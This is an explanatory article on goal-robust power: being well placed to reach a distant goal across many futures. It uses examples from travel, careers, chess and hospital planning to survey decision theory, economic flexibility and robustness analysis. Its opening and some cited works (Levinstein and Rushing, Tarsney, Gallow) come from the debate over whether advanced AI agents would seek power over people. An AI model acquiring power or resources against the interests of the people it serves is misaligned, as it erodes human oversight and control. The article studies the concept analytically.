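# Goal-robust power: being well placed to reach a distant goal whatever happens

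## What goal-robust power is

A person has goal-robust power when they are likely to reach a particular goal across many different futures, even though they cannot yet say which steps will get them there. The philosophers Levinstein and Rushing (2023) introduced the term in *Robustness and Resource Control* while asking whether advanced AI systems would seek power over people. In their simplest example, two people are taking a bus to the airport, and only one has enough money for a taxi if the bus breaks down. That person has more goal-robust power to reach the airport.

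If the bus to the airport runs, both travellers arrive in time and the one carrying taxi money doesn't spend it, so the money matters only when the bus fails. Suppose the bus fails on one trip in ten, and a taxi called from the roadside then reaches the airport in time four times out of five. The traveller without money arrives in time on 90% of trips and the traveller with money on 98% (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8). In Levinstein and Rushing's view, one agent is more powerful than another to the extent that its plans hold up better when the surroundings change. They don't regard the money as power in itself, but it lets its owner change the plan when something unexpected happens.

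In general, you have goal-robust power if you have positioned yourself to achieve your long-run goals in varying circumstances. In the limiting case, you get what you want "come what may". Short of that, you get it, or at least do well by your own standards, in a wide variety of possible futures. Hardly anyone is ever at the limit, because taxis break down too and snow can close the airport. In practice, then, we are nearly always comparing more of this power with less.

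The limiting case also raises the question of whether luck counts as power. Imagine a third traveller, whose neighbour drives to the airport every morning and always offers a lift. This traveller will almost certainly arrive without having done anything about it. The political theorist Brian Barry would have said that this is not power. Lukes and Haglund (2005) explain in *Power and Luck* that Barry defined luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as the amount by which trying raises that probability. On this account, an actor has more power the more opposition it can overcome. Keith Dowding, building on Barry, defined power as the probability of getting what you want if you act, across all the possible worlds that differ from the actual one only in other people's preferences.

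Barry and Dowding thus already held the goal fixed and varied the circumstances, though they varied only other people's preferences. Levinstein and Rushing let anything vary, including engines and the weather. They also don't distinguish power from luck. Lukes and Haglund give some reason to distrust that distinction, arguing that chance alone cannot plausibly explain outcomes that repeatedly match the same people's interests. The distinction matters little when estimating how likely someone is to reach a goal, because a dependable neighbour improves the chance of arriving as much as a banknote does. It matters much more when assigning credit or blame.

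### Three senses of power

Resource-control power is the ability to allocate, withhold or direct things and people that matter to humanity. The President of the United States has a great deal of it, and can move money and direct people on a scale nobody else can match. Levinstein and Rushing restrict the term to what matters to humanity because control of one of Jupiter's moons, though it might be vital to some project, would not settle humanity's fate as control of all the iron on earth would.

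Someone has goal-robust power when they are well placed to reach one fixed, distant goal however circumstances change. Early in a chess game, a player usually cannot see a route to checkmate, so she takes control of the central squares, which puts her in a good position to win whatever her opponent does later. She does not need to control anything that matters to people outside the game.

Goal-agnostic power lets the goal vary as well. It is an agent's likelihood of getting what it wants, as judged by an observer who doesn't know what that is. For example, an observer who knows nothing about a stranger's aims can still guess that ten million dollars would help with most of them. The judgment depends partly on the observer, so two people who agree about everything the stranger owns can disagree about how powerful he is if they have different ideas about what he probably wants.

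The three often go together, which is why one word has served for all of them, but not always. Levinstein and Rushing point out that the presidency gives someone a great deal of control over resources but is only moderately helpful towards unknown goals, because it gets in the way of so many of them. It would mostly distract someone whose goal is to play professional baseball, for example. Conversely, something can be very useful for a person's actual goal but less useful towards unknown ones. A season ticket for an airport train, valid for one named holder, may serve the traveller better than its price in cash, but an observer who did not know where she was going would still think her better off with the cash.

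Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds the same ambiguity in the ordinary concept. In one natural sense, power is the ability to bring about what you desire. Tarsney needs a notion that does not depend on desires, because the paper is about predicting the behaviour of agents whose final goals are unknown. Tarsney therefore counts an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. A chess player who has given up every prospect except winning might score poorly on this goal-agnostic measure and still be in an excellent position.

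This distinction overlaps with an older one in political theory, between power over people and power to do things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) takes Max Weber as the classic source for power over people. He defines power as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can carry out their own will despite resistance. For power to do things, the entry goes back to Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), where a man's power is his "present means to obtain some future apparent good". Goal-robust power is power in Hobbes's sense, a means to an end, and other people matter to it only where they help or hinder. Resource-control power includes power over people but also covers control of things such as oxygen and lithium.

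### Goals that need positioning and goals that do not

If you want a sandwich and have the ingredients at home, you can foresee every step and little is likely to go wrong, so preparing for trouble would only delay your meal. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives a similar example, an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. This agent has no reason to gather resources or develop better technology first, because doing so would delay the milk.

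If you want a job in technology several years from now, you cannot list the steps to it, because you do not know which firms will be hiring or what they will want. You can still take a computer science degree or a data science boot camp now. Levinstein and Rushing observe that this would leave you well placed even if Netflix went bankrupt, or if Python and R lost their dominant place in data science. But a position can be robust against some events and not others. A degree protects you if one employer fails or one language declines, but it helps much less if demand falls for programmers of every kind.

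How much preparation a goal takes depends on how much of the route to it you can foresee. Even next Thursday's lunch takes some arranging if the kitchen is empty and a storm is about to close the roads. Levinstein and Rushing hold that goal-robust power is generally rational to pursue when the goal is distant, though they allow exceptions, such as a fragile plan with a small chance of extreme success.

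### Why the same thing helps one person and not another

What counts as a good position depends first on the goal. Money helps with many things, but it does little for someone who wants to become a Catholic monk. A doctorate in finance can help someone make money but won't help them land a part in a Hollywood film. Gallow argues that if power means being able to pursue your own ends effectively, then which abilities are useful and what counts as a loss depend on those ends, so an observer who does not know an agent's ends will not know what power looks like for that agent.

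A position can be useful to occupy and still not be worth the effort of reaching. Gallow grants that being a billionaire might help, but would not try to become one, because the time it would take is worth more to Gallow than the wealth, even leaving aside the likelihood of failure. Similarly, taxi money is worth carrying if the traveller already has it, but if she had to work an extra shift to earn it and missed the bus as a result, she would have been better off without it.

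How well placed an agent is also depends on its other abilities. In an example from Levinstein and Rushing, owning a car helps someone who wants to be punctual for work far more if they can drive it. Similarly, chess positions that reliably lead to victory for one player may not do so for a weaker player who cannot find the winning moves.

In the capability approach to well-being, which the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen pioneered, a conversion factor is the degree to which a person can turn a resource into something they can actually do or be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) illustrates this with a bicycle, which gives far more mobility to someone who learned to ride as a child than to someone who never learned. The entry also includes factors outside the person, such as customs that forbid women to ride and a lack of decent roads, which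 make a bicycle less useful.

Sen's capability approach is a way of assessing how well people's lives can go, across many things they might value, whereas goal-robust power concerns a single goal that may have nothing to do with well-being. But his bicycle example helps show that a driver needs more than a licence for a car to be useful. She also needs fuel, a passable road and a legal right to use the car, and a change in any of these can weaken her position even if she and the car stay exactly as they were.

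### Position, fixed plan and policy

An agent's position is everything about its present situation that affects what it can do next. The traveller's position includes her money, her skills, her commitments (such as a promise to pick up a friend on the way) and her surroundings (such as how many taxis work that stretch of road).

A fixed plan is a list of actions that a traveller settles in advance and carries out whatever happens, such as walking to the stop, boarding the ten o'clock bus and getting off at the terminal. A policy is a rule for what to do next given what has happened so far. The traveller's policy might be to take the bus, call a taxi if the bus breaks down, and ask passing drivers for a lift if no taxi comes within ten minutes. Decision theorists make the idea exact with a decision tree, a diagram in which choices and chance events branch out from the present towards the possible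 outcomes. A strategy, in Tarsney's sense, assigns an action, or a probability for each available action, to every point in the tree where the agent has to choose. Someone could write out a complete strategy for a bus ride but not for a career, so a real person's career policy is bound to be rougher, such as learning whatever employers are currently asking for.

Levinstein and Rushing explain what they mean by planning with a phrase from the psychologist William James, "fixed end, varying means". In *The Principles of Psychology* (1918, first published in 1890), James compared iron filings with Romeo. Filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card forever and never go round it. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he soon climbs it or finds another way. Romeo's end is fixed and his path can change indefinitely, whereas the filings follow a fixed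 path and reach the magnet only if nothing blocks them. So when Levinstein and Rushing write of robust plans, they mean something much closer to a policy than to a fixed list of actions.

Position and policy depend on each other. A traveller with plenty of money who follows a fixed plan will stay on her bus after it breaks down. Her companion may know to call a taxi but be unable to pay for one.

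Gallow raises a doubt that applies to any definition of this kind. If power means the ability to pursue your ends effectively without incurring costs, then it is useful by definition, but only in the way that cost-free birthday candles are useful. The doubt is fair, because nobody learns much from hearing that it is good to be well placed. It is more informative to ask which positions are good for a given goal and agent, how much better they are than the alternatives, and what the agent must give up to reach them. Levinstein and Rushing offer examples and some general remarks on these questions, but their twelve-page essay contains no formal model, so it provides no way to calculate how robust a position is. The mathematics for that comes from other fields, chiefly decision theory and operations research (the study of how to plan and run complex activities), where people worked on the problem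 long before it had this name.

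## Why a distant goal calls for a good position more than a detailed plan

One way to make goal-robust power exact is to define the value of a position s as the highest probability of reaching goal g from s under any policy. This formula is a reconstruction, because Levinstein and Rushing describe this kind of power only in words. It keeps the goal fixed, as they do, and an agent's ability to change its means counts toward the value. Computer scientists use the same quantity to check whether a machine or program will reach the state it should.

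### Calculating the value of a position

The calculation starts at the goal and works backwards. A position in which the agent has already reached the goal has value 1. A position from which nothing the agent does can lead to the goal has value 0, and *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012) calls it a dead end. For any other position, take each available action, list the positions it might lead to, and average their values, weighting each by its probability. The value of the position is the average for the best action:

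V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a, taken in position s, leads to position s′, and the sum runs over every possible next position. Mathematicians call this a Bellman equation, after Richard Bellman.

Of the two travellers on their way to the airport, the one with taxi money is in a position worth 0.8 after a breakdown, because taxis arrive in time four times out of five. The one without money can't arrive in time, so her position is worth 0. One step earlier, at the bus stop, the weighted averages are 0.98 with the money and 0.9 without it, which match the chances of arriving given earlier. The money improves a traveller's position at the stop because it improves the position she would be in after a breakdown, even though a breakdown is unlikely.

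The equation sometimes has more than one solution. Suppose the stranded traveller can also wait at the roadside, which leaves her where she was. Her value must then equal the larger of 0.8 and itself, and 0.8, 0.9 and 1 all satisfy that. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019) notes that the correct value is the smallest solution. Here that is 0.8, because waiting forever would never get her to an airport.

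A position has to include everything that affects what can happen next. For a traveller who must collect her passport before a noon flight, it includes the time and whether she has the passport. *Exact Model-Free Policy Iteration for Co-safe LTL Planning* (2026) handles goals of several parts by adding a record of progress to the description of the state. Once the description is complete, the best policy can ignore how the agent got there. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives the standard result that there is always a policy that attains the maximum by looking only at the present state. Where an opponent makes some of the moves, as in chess, the calculation uses the lowest value at those points instead of an average.

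The value counts only the chance of success, so spending money or time matters only if it reduces the chance of success later. The value also doesn't favour caution, since an agent that is nearly out of money may have its best chance in bold play, which means staking as much as is useful on each bet.

A single probability also hides how much a position's value depends on the assumptions behind it. Suppose a traveller has no taxi money but is on a line where only one bus in fifty breaks down. Her position has a value of 0.98, the same as that of the traveller with money on the less reliable line. If a strike stopped every bus, she would have no chance of arriving, while the other traveller would still arrive four times out of five. Their positions are equally good only if the breakdown rates are right. Under deep uncertainty, when nobody knows or agrees on the probabilities, it is safer to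 calculate the value using several different sets of probabilities than to rely on one figure.

### Why a separate plan for each future gives too high a figure

A policy may use only what has happened so far. This rule is easy to break by accident when comparing futures on paper.

Suppose two roads lead through the mountains to an airport and snow has blocked one of them. The two are equally likely to be blocked, and a driver finds out which one is only when it is too late to turn round. She has a 50% chance of arriving, because she has to choose a road before she knows which is open. Someone who picks the best plan for each possible future and averages the results will wrongly conclude that she is certain to arrive, since one road is open in each future.

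If a sign at the fork shows which road is open, the driver really is certain to arrive, but the calculation that picks a plan for each future gives the same answer as before. So besides overstating the value, that method misses the difference between a driver who will learn which road is open before she has to choose and one who won't. Leaving an hour earlier would also make her certain to arrive, because she would have time to turn back from a blocked road, and the method would miss that too.

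Decision analysts describe the gap with an imaginary clairvoyant who can answer any clear question of fact. Chávez and Shachter (1995), in *Decision Flexibility*, define the brittleness of an action as the average amount by which it falls short of what the agent could have achieved by choosing after hearing the clairvoyant's answer. They prove that the least brittle action is the one with the highest expected utility. What the agent could have achieved with the clairvoyant's help doesn't depend on which action she actually takes, so the action with the highest average utility falls short of it by the least.

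If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the probability of reaching a goal is an expected utility. A position's value, calculated correctly, therefore already includes the benefit of flexibility, and adding a bonus for keeping options open counts that benefit twice.

This holds only for events that somebody thought to include in the calculation. Chávez and Shachter imagine a planner who has to ferry missionaries across a river with cannibals on both banks. The planner allows for a snapped oar and a sudden storm, but the boat springs a leak and sinks. A clairvoyant could not have helped, because the planner would have had to ask about leaks. Chávez and Shachter suggest studying how a strategy responds to the uncertainties we can list for clues about how it will respond to those we can't. This is reasonable, but it doesn't guarantee that the strategy will handle an unlisted problem, just as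 carrying spare oars doesn't protect a boat against leaks.

### A project of twenty steps

If a project has no fallback, it succeeds only if every step does. When each step fails one time in ten, each additional step multiplies the probability of success by 0.9. A one-step project therefore succeeds with probability 0.9, and a twenty-step project with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12.

Now suppose each step has a fallback that also fails one time in ten. If the fallback fails independently of the main route, both fail only one time in a hundred, and all twenty steps succeed with probability 0.99²⁰, about 0.82. But if whatever stops the main route often stops the fallback too, the fallback might fail half the times it is needed. Each step then fails one time in twenty, and the project succeeds with probability 0.95²⁰, about 0.36.

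| Steps | No fallback | Fallback that fails half the time when needed | Independent fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.08 | 0.61 |

For one step, an independent fallback raises the chance of success from 0.90 to 0.99. That is worth having if it's easy to arrange, but many people would reasonably not bother. Over twenty steps, having such a fallback at each step makes success nearly seven times as likely. The improvement in percentage points is greatest at around 25 steps and then shrinks, because even a one-in-a-hundred chance of failure at each step makes failure likely over a long enough project.

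Shared causes of failure matter more the more steps a project has. With one step, an independent fallback raises the chance of success by only four percentage points compared with a fallback that fails half the time it is needed. With twenty steps, the difference is 46 points. Levinstein and Rushing observe that a bus and a taxi both depend on the traffic, while a train depends on the state of the track. Money for a taxi therefore helps a traveller if the bus breaks down, but she needs a train if the only road to the airport is jammed.

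Causes shared between steps have the opposite effect. If a single sponsor pays for all twenty steps, and the only thing that can go wrong is that the sponsor withdraws before the work begins, the steps succeed or fail together. The project then succeeds nine times out of ten, however many steps it has. A goal is distant in the sense that matters here when many separate things can go wrong on the way to it, not just when it requires many tasks.

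The example also shows why a second detailed plan is a poor substitute for a good position. If the planner prepares two independent projects of twenty steps and must carry each out as written, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − 0.12)², or about 0.23. The planner who could switch routes at any step had the same twenty main routes and twenty spare ones, but succeeded with probability 0.82 because they could combine steps from both plans.

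The planner also doesn't need a separate fallback for each step. Suppose she instead keeps enough money for three repairs, which she can use on whichever steps fail. She can try only one repair per failed step, and each repair has a one in ten chance of failing. The project now succeeds with probability 0.73, compared with 0.82 if she had a fallback for each of the twenty steps. On average only two steps fail, and she doesn't have to know in advance which ones. This depends on the money being useful at every step. If it could repair only the first ten, any failure in the last ten would end the project.

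### What economists mean by flexibility

Economists studied this long before anyone wrote about power-seeking machines. Hart (1937) argued in *Anticipations, Business Planning, and the Cycle* that uncertainty makes firms plan flexibly, and that uncertainty about the capital market in particular leads them to stay liquid by holding cash or things they can sell quickly.

Two years later George Stigler compared two factories, in an example that Chávez and Shachter retell. Both are cheapest to run at the same level of output. One is cheaper than the other at exactly that level but much more expensive above or below it. Suppose the specialised factory makes an article for $10 at that level and $15 at any other, while the adaptable factory makes one for $11 at that level and $12 at any other. If demand is always at the best level, the specialised factory is cheaper by a dollar per article. If demand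 is away from that level more than a quarter of the time, and equally often above and below it, the adaptable factory is cheaper on average. In 1962 Thomas Marschak and Richard Nelson extended Stigler's idea from factories to sequences of decisions, where an early choice affects which later ones are possible.

This is closer to flexibility as applied to goals, meaning how many useful future actions a present choice leaves available. Operations researchers later developed a measure of it, the robustness ratio, which is the share of acceptable outcomes still reachable after a first decision.

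Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a menu now and an item from it later. Such a person has a preference for flexibility if she always considers a menu at least as good as any smaller menu contained in it. She may also prefer two menus combined to either one alone. In an example from Ahn and Sarver (2013), a diner doesn't know whether she will want salad or steak this evening. Suppose she thinks each equally likely, and the dish she turns out to want is worth 10 to her and the other 4. A restaurant serving only one of the dishes is then worth 7 on average, but a restaurant serving both is worth 10. Kreps proved that preferences of this kind fit a person who is uncertain about her future tastes.

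The traveller knows what she wants but is unsure what will get her there. We can value her menu in nearly the same way as the diner's, replacing how much the diner will enjoy each dish with the probability that each action reaches the airport in each set of circumstances. The menu's value is then the average chance of success across those circumstances, given the best action available in each. But different additions to the menu are useful. A bus to the beach adds nothing for someone who must get to the airport and can't reach it from the beach, though it may be worth something to a person who could wake up wanting to swim. Kreps's diner is in some ways closer to goal-agnostic power, because she is herself the observer who doesn't yet know what the goal will be.

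The two kinds of uncertainty can be hard to tell apart from outside. A man who packs both boots and sandals may not know what the weather will be, or what he will feel like wearing. *Contingent preference for flexibility* (2013) separates them by letting outside circumstances decide which options will be on the menu and the person's taste decide which of those she likes best. The diner can then be unsure both whether the kitchen will have steak and whether she will want it. Krishna and Sadowski extend Kreps's approach to choices over many periods, again using a Bellman equation, in which the value of a menu depends on the value of the menus that will follow.

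Kreps's theorem does not require the person to say why she wants a larger menu. Nehring (1999) reads a preference for flexibility as a possible response to events that a person expects but cannot foresee in detail. That fits the missionaries' planner, who might sensibly want a bigger boat without having thought of leaks. Ahn and Sarver show how to recognise someone who has completely overlooked some of her future tastes, by comparing the menus she chooses with what she later picks from them. These results describe a coherent preference for open options, but they don't show that people who keep their options open do better. That depends on what they will learn and what they give up to keep those options.

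### Why expected information makes flexibility worth more

The freedom to decide next year is worth little if you will know no more then than you do today, because you would only make the same decision later. Jones and Ostroy (1984), in *Flexibility and Uncertainty*, made this precise by relating the value of flexibility to how much information an agent expects to receive. They had in mind decisions such as holding liquid assets or delaying an investment that is hard to undo. By their definition, as Graham-Tomasi (1993) explains in *Quasi-Option Value*, one position is more flexible than another if you can reach more new positions from it, whatever happens and whatever you are willing to spend on moving. This test can't rank many pairs of positions, because each costs less to leave for some destinations and more for others.

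A student wants a job in technology. In three years employers will be hiring in only one of two specialities, and she thinks there is a 60% chance that it will be databases and a 40% chance that it will be graphics. A specialised course in databases guarantees her a job if employers are hiring in databases, so it gives her a 60% chance. A general course lets her choose a speciality in her final year but trains her less thoroughly, so she has a 90% chance of getting a job if she chooses correctly.

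If she expects to learn nothing before the final year, she will still choose databases then, and the general course gives her only 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so she should specialise now. If she expects to know for certain by then which speciality is hiring, the general course gives her 0.9. The two courses are equally good when she expects to choose correctly two times out of three. The courses are the same in each case, so the better choice depends only on how much she expects to learn.

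The general course is worth taking only if the news arrives before she chooses her speciality and she can act on it, which she can't if the graphics classes are full. The benefit of choosing later must also be greater than the loss of training. If the general course gave her only a 55% chance of a job even in the right speciality, perfect information would not make up for the weaker training. The same conditions apply to a fallback. Taxi money doesn't help a traveller who learns about the breakdown too late to reach the airport by taxi, or who missed her bus while earning the fare.

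Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher had found a similar effect in 1974, in decisions about developing wilderness. A planner who expects to learn more about the benefits of preserving an area should put an extra value on leaving it alone, which they called quasi-option value. Graham-Tomasi explains that the effect does not depend on a dislike of risk. He applies it to tropical rainforest, where the prospect of better research is itself a reason to conserve more now, even though the research may show that the forest is worth less than we think. Loggers can still cut the forest down next year if the research shows that, but nobody can restore it in time if they cut it down now and the research then shows it was worth keeping.

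*Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein 1980) tests how far this reasoning goes. In Epstein's simplest case, an agent can either make a decision now that fixes everything later or leave the choice open. If leaving it open is best when she expects a little information, it is still best when she expects more, whatever her goal. He then considers a planner who may pave over farmland for highways but cannot turn a highway back into a farm. With the type of preferences Epstein assumes, the better the information the planner expects, the less land it is best to pave at first. Being unable to tell two reports apart matters only if one would lead the planner to pave more next year and the other would not.

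Saving money, however, does not follow the pattern. Epstein imagines someone who divides her wealth between three periods of consumption. Her savings from the first period earn a known return, and her savings from the second earn an uncertain one. If she will get better information about the uncertain return before the second period, she has reasons both to save more and to save less in the first, even though spending is irreversible and saving keeps her options open. Saving more would leave her more money to use well, but she will also manage any given amount of savings better, so she has less need to worry about the future.

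Which reason is stronger depends on her relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar of spending falls as she gets richer. When it is exactly 1, doubling her spending halves the value of another dollar, and the prospect of better information doesn't change how much she saves in the first period. That prospect makes her save more if her risk aversion is below 1, but if it is above 1 she saves less, which is the less flexible course. Epstein finds a similar ambiguity for a firm that must order machines before hiring workers.

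Epstein's saver cares about how much she consumes in each period, but something similar can happen with a single goal that is either reached or missed. Suppose a traveller can reach an island on either of two boats, only one of which will sail today, and each ticket costs $20 with no refund. If she must buy before anyone knows which boat will sail, she needs $40 to be certain of crossing. If the harbour office will announce it first, she needs only $20, and she has reason to carry more only if she doubts the announcement or has some other use for the money. Better information makes a choice of boats more useful to her but reduces the reserve she needs.

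### Rawls on leaving decisions until later

In *A Theory of Justice*, the philosopher John Rawls (1999) says that a rational plan for a whole life is less specific about the more distant future. It insures against broad contingencies and provides general means, and the person fills in the details as she learns more about her circumstances and wants. Under his principle of postponement, we should, other things being equal, plan now to keep our alternatives open if we may later want to do one of several things but don't yet know which. He warns against thinking of a rational life plan as a "detailed blueprint".

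As he states it, the principle is about not knowing what we will want, so it is closer to Kreps's diner than to the traveller. His other principles cover uncertainty about means. Under one, we pursue a given objective in the most effective way, and under another, we prefer a plan that makes some of our aims more likely to succeed and none less likely. For someone with a single fixed goal, this means choosing the position with the highest value. The phrase "other things being equal" matters as much here as it did for the student, because keeping alternatives open usually means giving something up.

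Rawls also says that we should keep improving a plan only while the likely benefit is worth the time and effort, and that a satisfactory plan is often good enough. In the twenty-step project, the chance of reaching the last step without leaving the main route is 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.14. If a change of route alters what the later steps require, detailed instructions for the twentieth step will probably be wasted, though they take as much work to write as instructions for the first. Preparing for every case would be even worse, because twenty steps with two possible outcomes each make more than a million sequences. The planner would do better to work out the next few steps carefully and put the rest of her effort into things that will be useful on many routes.

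## Measuring how many ways to the goal a first step leaves open

A planner who postpones later steps still has to choose the first. To calculate the value of the position that step leads to, she would need a probability for everything that could happen afterwards, and planners in government and business seldom have such probabilities. In 1972 the operations researchers Jonathan Rosenhead, Martin Elton and Shiv Gupta proposed a simpler measure that requires only a list of acceptable outcomes and some counting.

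### The robustness ratio

The planner begins by choosing a date to plan for, called the planning horizon, and lists every outcome at that date that she would accept. She then takes each decision she could make now and works out which of the listed outcomes she could still reach after making it. The robustness ratio of a decision, as Rosenhead (2013) defines it in *Robustness Analysis*, is the number of acceptable outcomes still within reach divided by the total number of acceptable outcomes:

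rᵢ = n(Sᵢ) / n(S)

Here S is the set of acceptable outcomes, Sᵢ is the subset she can still reach after decision dᵢ, and n gives the number of members in a set. Only the first decision commits her, because she can still change her plans for what follows. The Institute for Manufacturing's *Robustness Analysis* describes the method as a way of using this difference between decisions and plans to stay flexible.

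Suppose health officials in a growing town are planning hospital care for fifteen years from now. They list ten arrangements they would accept, each combining wards, clinics and home nursing in a different way. They could start by buying a large site outside the town or by extending the old hospital in the centre. Buying the site leaves six of the ten arrangements possible, a ratio of 0.6, while extending the hospital leaves three, a ratio of 0.3.

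The officials then consider what would happen if the government cut their budget. They could afford only four of the ten arrangements, so only those four would be acceptable. The new site leads to none of them, but the extension leads to three, so the ratios are 0 and 0.75.

| | Acceptable outcomes | New site keeps | Extension keeps | Ratio for new site | Ratio for extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
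| Budget grows | 10 | 6 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Budget is cut | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.75 |

Which first step looks better depends on which futures the officials consider and how they combine the results. If they average the two ratios, the extension scores 0.525 and the new site 0.3. If they pool the outcomes, the two steps tie, because each keeps six of the fourteen outcomes across both futures. If they weight the ratios by probability, the new site scores higher only if they think the budget has more than a 71% chance of growing.

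None of these calculations accounts for how many ways to succeed the officials need. If every route on their list were certain to work, one would be enough. The extension would then guarantee the town an acceptable hospital in both futures, while the new site would do so only if the budget grew. Six routes are better than three only because some of them may fail, and the ratio doesn't account for the chance of failure.

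Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, point out that choosing the decision with the highest robustness ratio gives the same answer as the Laplace criterion, if an acceptable outcome counts as 1 and any other as 0. The Laplace criterion treats all the possibilities as equally likely and maximises expected utility. The measure's inventors knew of this connection. If exactly one of the ten arrangements will turn out to suit the town, and each is equally likely to be the one, the new site has a 60% chance of having kept the right arrangement open. In that special case, the robustness ratio equals the value of the position. A planner who uses the ratio this way is assuming probabilities, even though she never writes them down.

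### What the count leaves out

The ratio depends heavily on who draws up the list. Suppose the six arrangements on the new site differ mainly in the layout of the same building, and a second official lists them as two. There are now six acceptable outcomes, of which the new site keeps two open and the extension three. The ratios become 0.33 and 0.5, so the extension now ranks higher. An official who wanted the new site could raise its ratio by describing its outcomes in finer detail. People can also disagree about which outcomes are acceptable; patients without cars, for example, might strike out every arrangement on the edge of town.

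The ratio also doesn't reflect how hard each route is. Suppose each of the six routes from the new site has a 10% chance of working and each of the three from the extension has a 50% chance. If the routes succeed or fail independently and the officials can try them one after another, their chance of success is 47% from the new site (1 − 0.9⁶) and 88% from the extension (1 − 0.5³). If all six routes from the new site needed the same new road, the chance of success there could be as low as 10%, and the ratio would still be 0.6.

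Another weakness is that a decision can get a low ratio because it has already solved the problem. If the officials could build an arrangement today that would serve the town well whatever happened, building it would leave open only one of the ten acceptable outcomes, giving a ratio of 0.1. The ratio measures freedom to choose later, which matters little to officials who can already be sure of success.

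These faults matter less when the routes are similarly difficult and the same person has described them all in similar detail. The exercise also helps people find a first step that rules out nearly every route, which they can easily overlook when they discuss only their favorite plan.

A first decision can also leave bad outcomes open. *Scenario-Robustness Methodology* (Rizakou, 1995) measures the share of undesirable outcomes still possible after a decision, called debility, and combines it with robustness in a single score with an adjustable weight. Suppose five outcomes would be disastrous for the town, such as running out of money with the hospital half built. If the new site leaves four of them open and the extension leaves one, their debilities are 0.8 and 0.2. One simple score is robustness multiplied by a weight w, minus debility multiplied by 1 − w. The new site then scores higher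 only if w is more than two-thirds, which means the officials care more than twice as much about keeping good outcomes open as about closing off bad ones.

Whether debility should count depends on who will make the later choices. A traveller is no worse off for having the option of a bus to the beach, since she doesn't have to take it. But the officials may lose control of the project to a new government or run out of money halfway through, and then they can't count on avoiding the bad outcomes they left open.

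Rizakou applied both measures to planning services for people with HIV and AIDS in Britain. Nobody knew how many patients there would be, which drugs would become available or when. A computer model called AIDSPLAN estimated the resources that different groups of patients would need, from forecasts of patient numbers for 1996 and 1999 and from three scenarios for drug treatment. Rizakou rated possible configurations of services under each scenario and worked out which of them each initial decision could lead to. Rizakou then ranked the decisions by robustness and debility under three formulations of the problem.

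Rizakou also wanted to measure how uncertain such a situation is, and preferred to use the coefficient of concordance. It equals 1 when the configurations rank in the same order in every scenario, and is lower the more the rankings differ. This is useful because a planner doesn't need to know which future will happen if the same configurations are best in all of them. Rizakou particularly valued the reflection and negotiation that the method prompted, which brought in considerations other than flexibility. That is a benefit, but a planning exercise can't show that services chosen this way would have treated patients better.

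### Allowing for uncertainty that nobody modelled

A planner who has probabilities can calculate the value of a position, but no model includes everything that matters. Shachter and Mandelbaum (2013), in *A Measure of Decision Flexibility*, propose to compensate by exaggerating the uncertainty already in the model and seeing which plan holds up better.

Shachter and Mandelbaum want a measure that covers two kinds of flexibility in a plan, which they call robust and adaptive. An investment has robust flexibility if it does reasonably well in most market conditions, and adaptive flexibility if its owner can easily exchange it for another when the market changes. Rosenhead's ratio counts only what a planner can still choose, so it can miss robust flexibility altogether, as with the hospital that would serve the town whatever happened.

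Their measure uses the certain equivalent of a plan, which is the guaranteed sum of money that a person would consider exactly as good as the plan's uncertain result. For someone who dislikes risk, this is less than the average result. They assume that her dislike of risk, r, is the same however rich she is, which gives the formula

CE(X | r) = −(1/r) ln E[e^(−rX)]

where X is the plan's uncertain result in money and E stands for the average. They then stretch the range of possible results by a factor k. For a person of this kind, stretching the results of two plans affects her choice between them exactly as multiplying r by k would. One plan is more flexible than another if its certain equivalent is at least as high for every k above some level. It dominates the other in flexibility if this is true for every k from 1 upwards.

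When the results follow a normal distribution, the certain equivalent is the average minus kr/2 times the variance. Suppose a specialised factory earns $100,000 a year on average with a standard deviation of $20,000, and an adaptable one earns $95,000 with a standard deviation of $10,000. If r is 0.02 per thousand dollars, their certain equivalents are 100 − 4k and 95 − k, in thousands of dollars. With the uncertainty as modelled (k = 1), the specialised factory is better by 96 to 94. With twice as much (k = 2), the adaptable factory is better by 93 to 92. The two are equal when k is about 1.67, so the adaptable factory is more flexible but doesn't dominate. The owner can then judge whether she has missed enough uncertainty to raise k above 1.67, which is easier than listing what she has missed.

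Shachter and Mandelbaum's measure avoids one oddity of the robustness ratio. If somebody thinks of an eleventh acceptable arrangement that only the extension could lead to, the new site's ratio falls from 0.6 to 0.55, though it still leads to the same six arrangements. Under their measure, a new alternative can't reduce the flexibility of any plan, because the certain equivalent never falls when someone gains an option.

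But the certain equivalent approaches the worst possible result as k grows, so a comparison of flexibility alone ends up depending only on the worst cases. By this definition, a guaranteed dollar is more flexible than a 99% chance of a million dollars and a 1% chance of nothing. The dollar doesn't dominate the gamble, so a sensible person would look at how large k has to be before she prefers the dollar. Shachter and Mandelbaum describe the method's assumptions as hard to justify, and think its best use may be to prompt people to invent better plans.

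For a goal that someone either reaches or misses, the choice of k doesn't affect how plans rank. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, two plans can differ only in their chance of success, and the likelier plan has the higher certain equivalent for every k. Shachter and Mandelbaum mention that for some problems k could be applied to the probability of completing a mission instead of to money. Suppose one plan's chance of success is either 90% or 50%, depending on which of two equally credible experts is right, and another's is 65% according to both. The first plan has a 70% chance on average, so anyone who trusts those figures should choose it, but applying a large enough k to the probabilities favours the second. That extra caution makes sense only if the figures, or the way of averaging them, are flawed.

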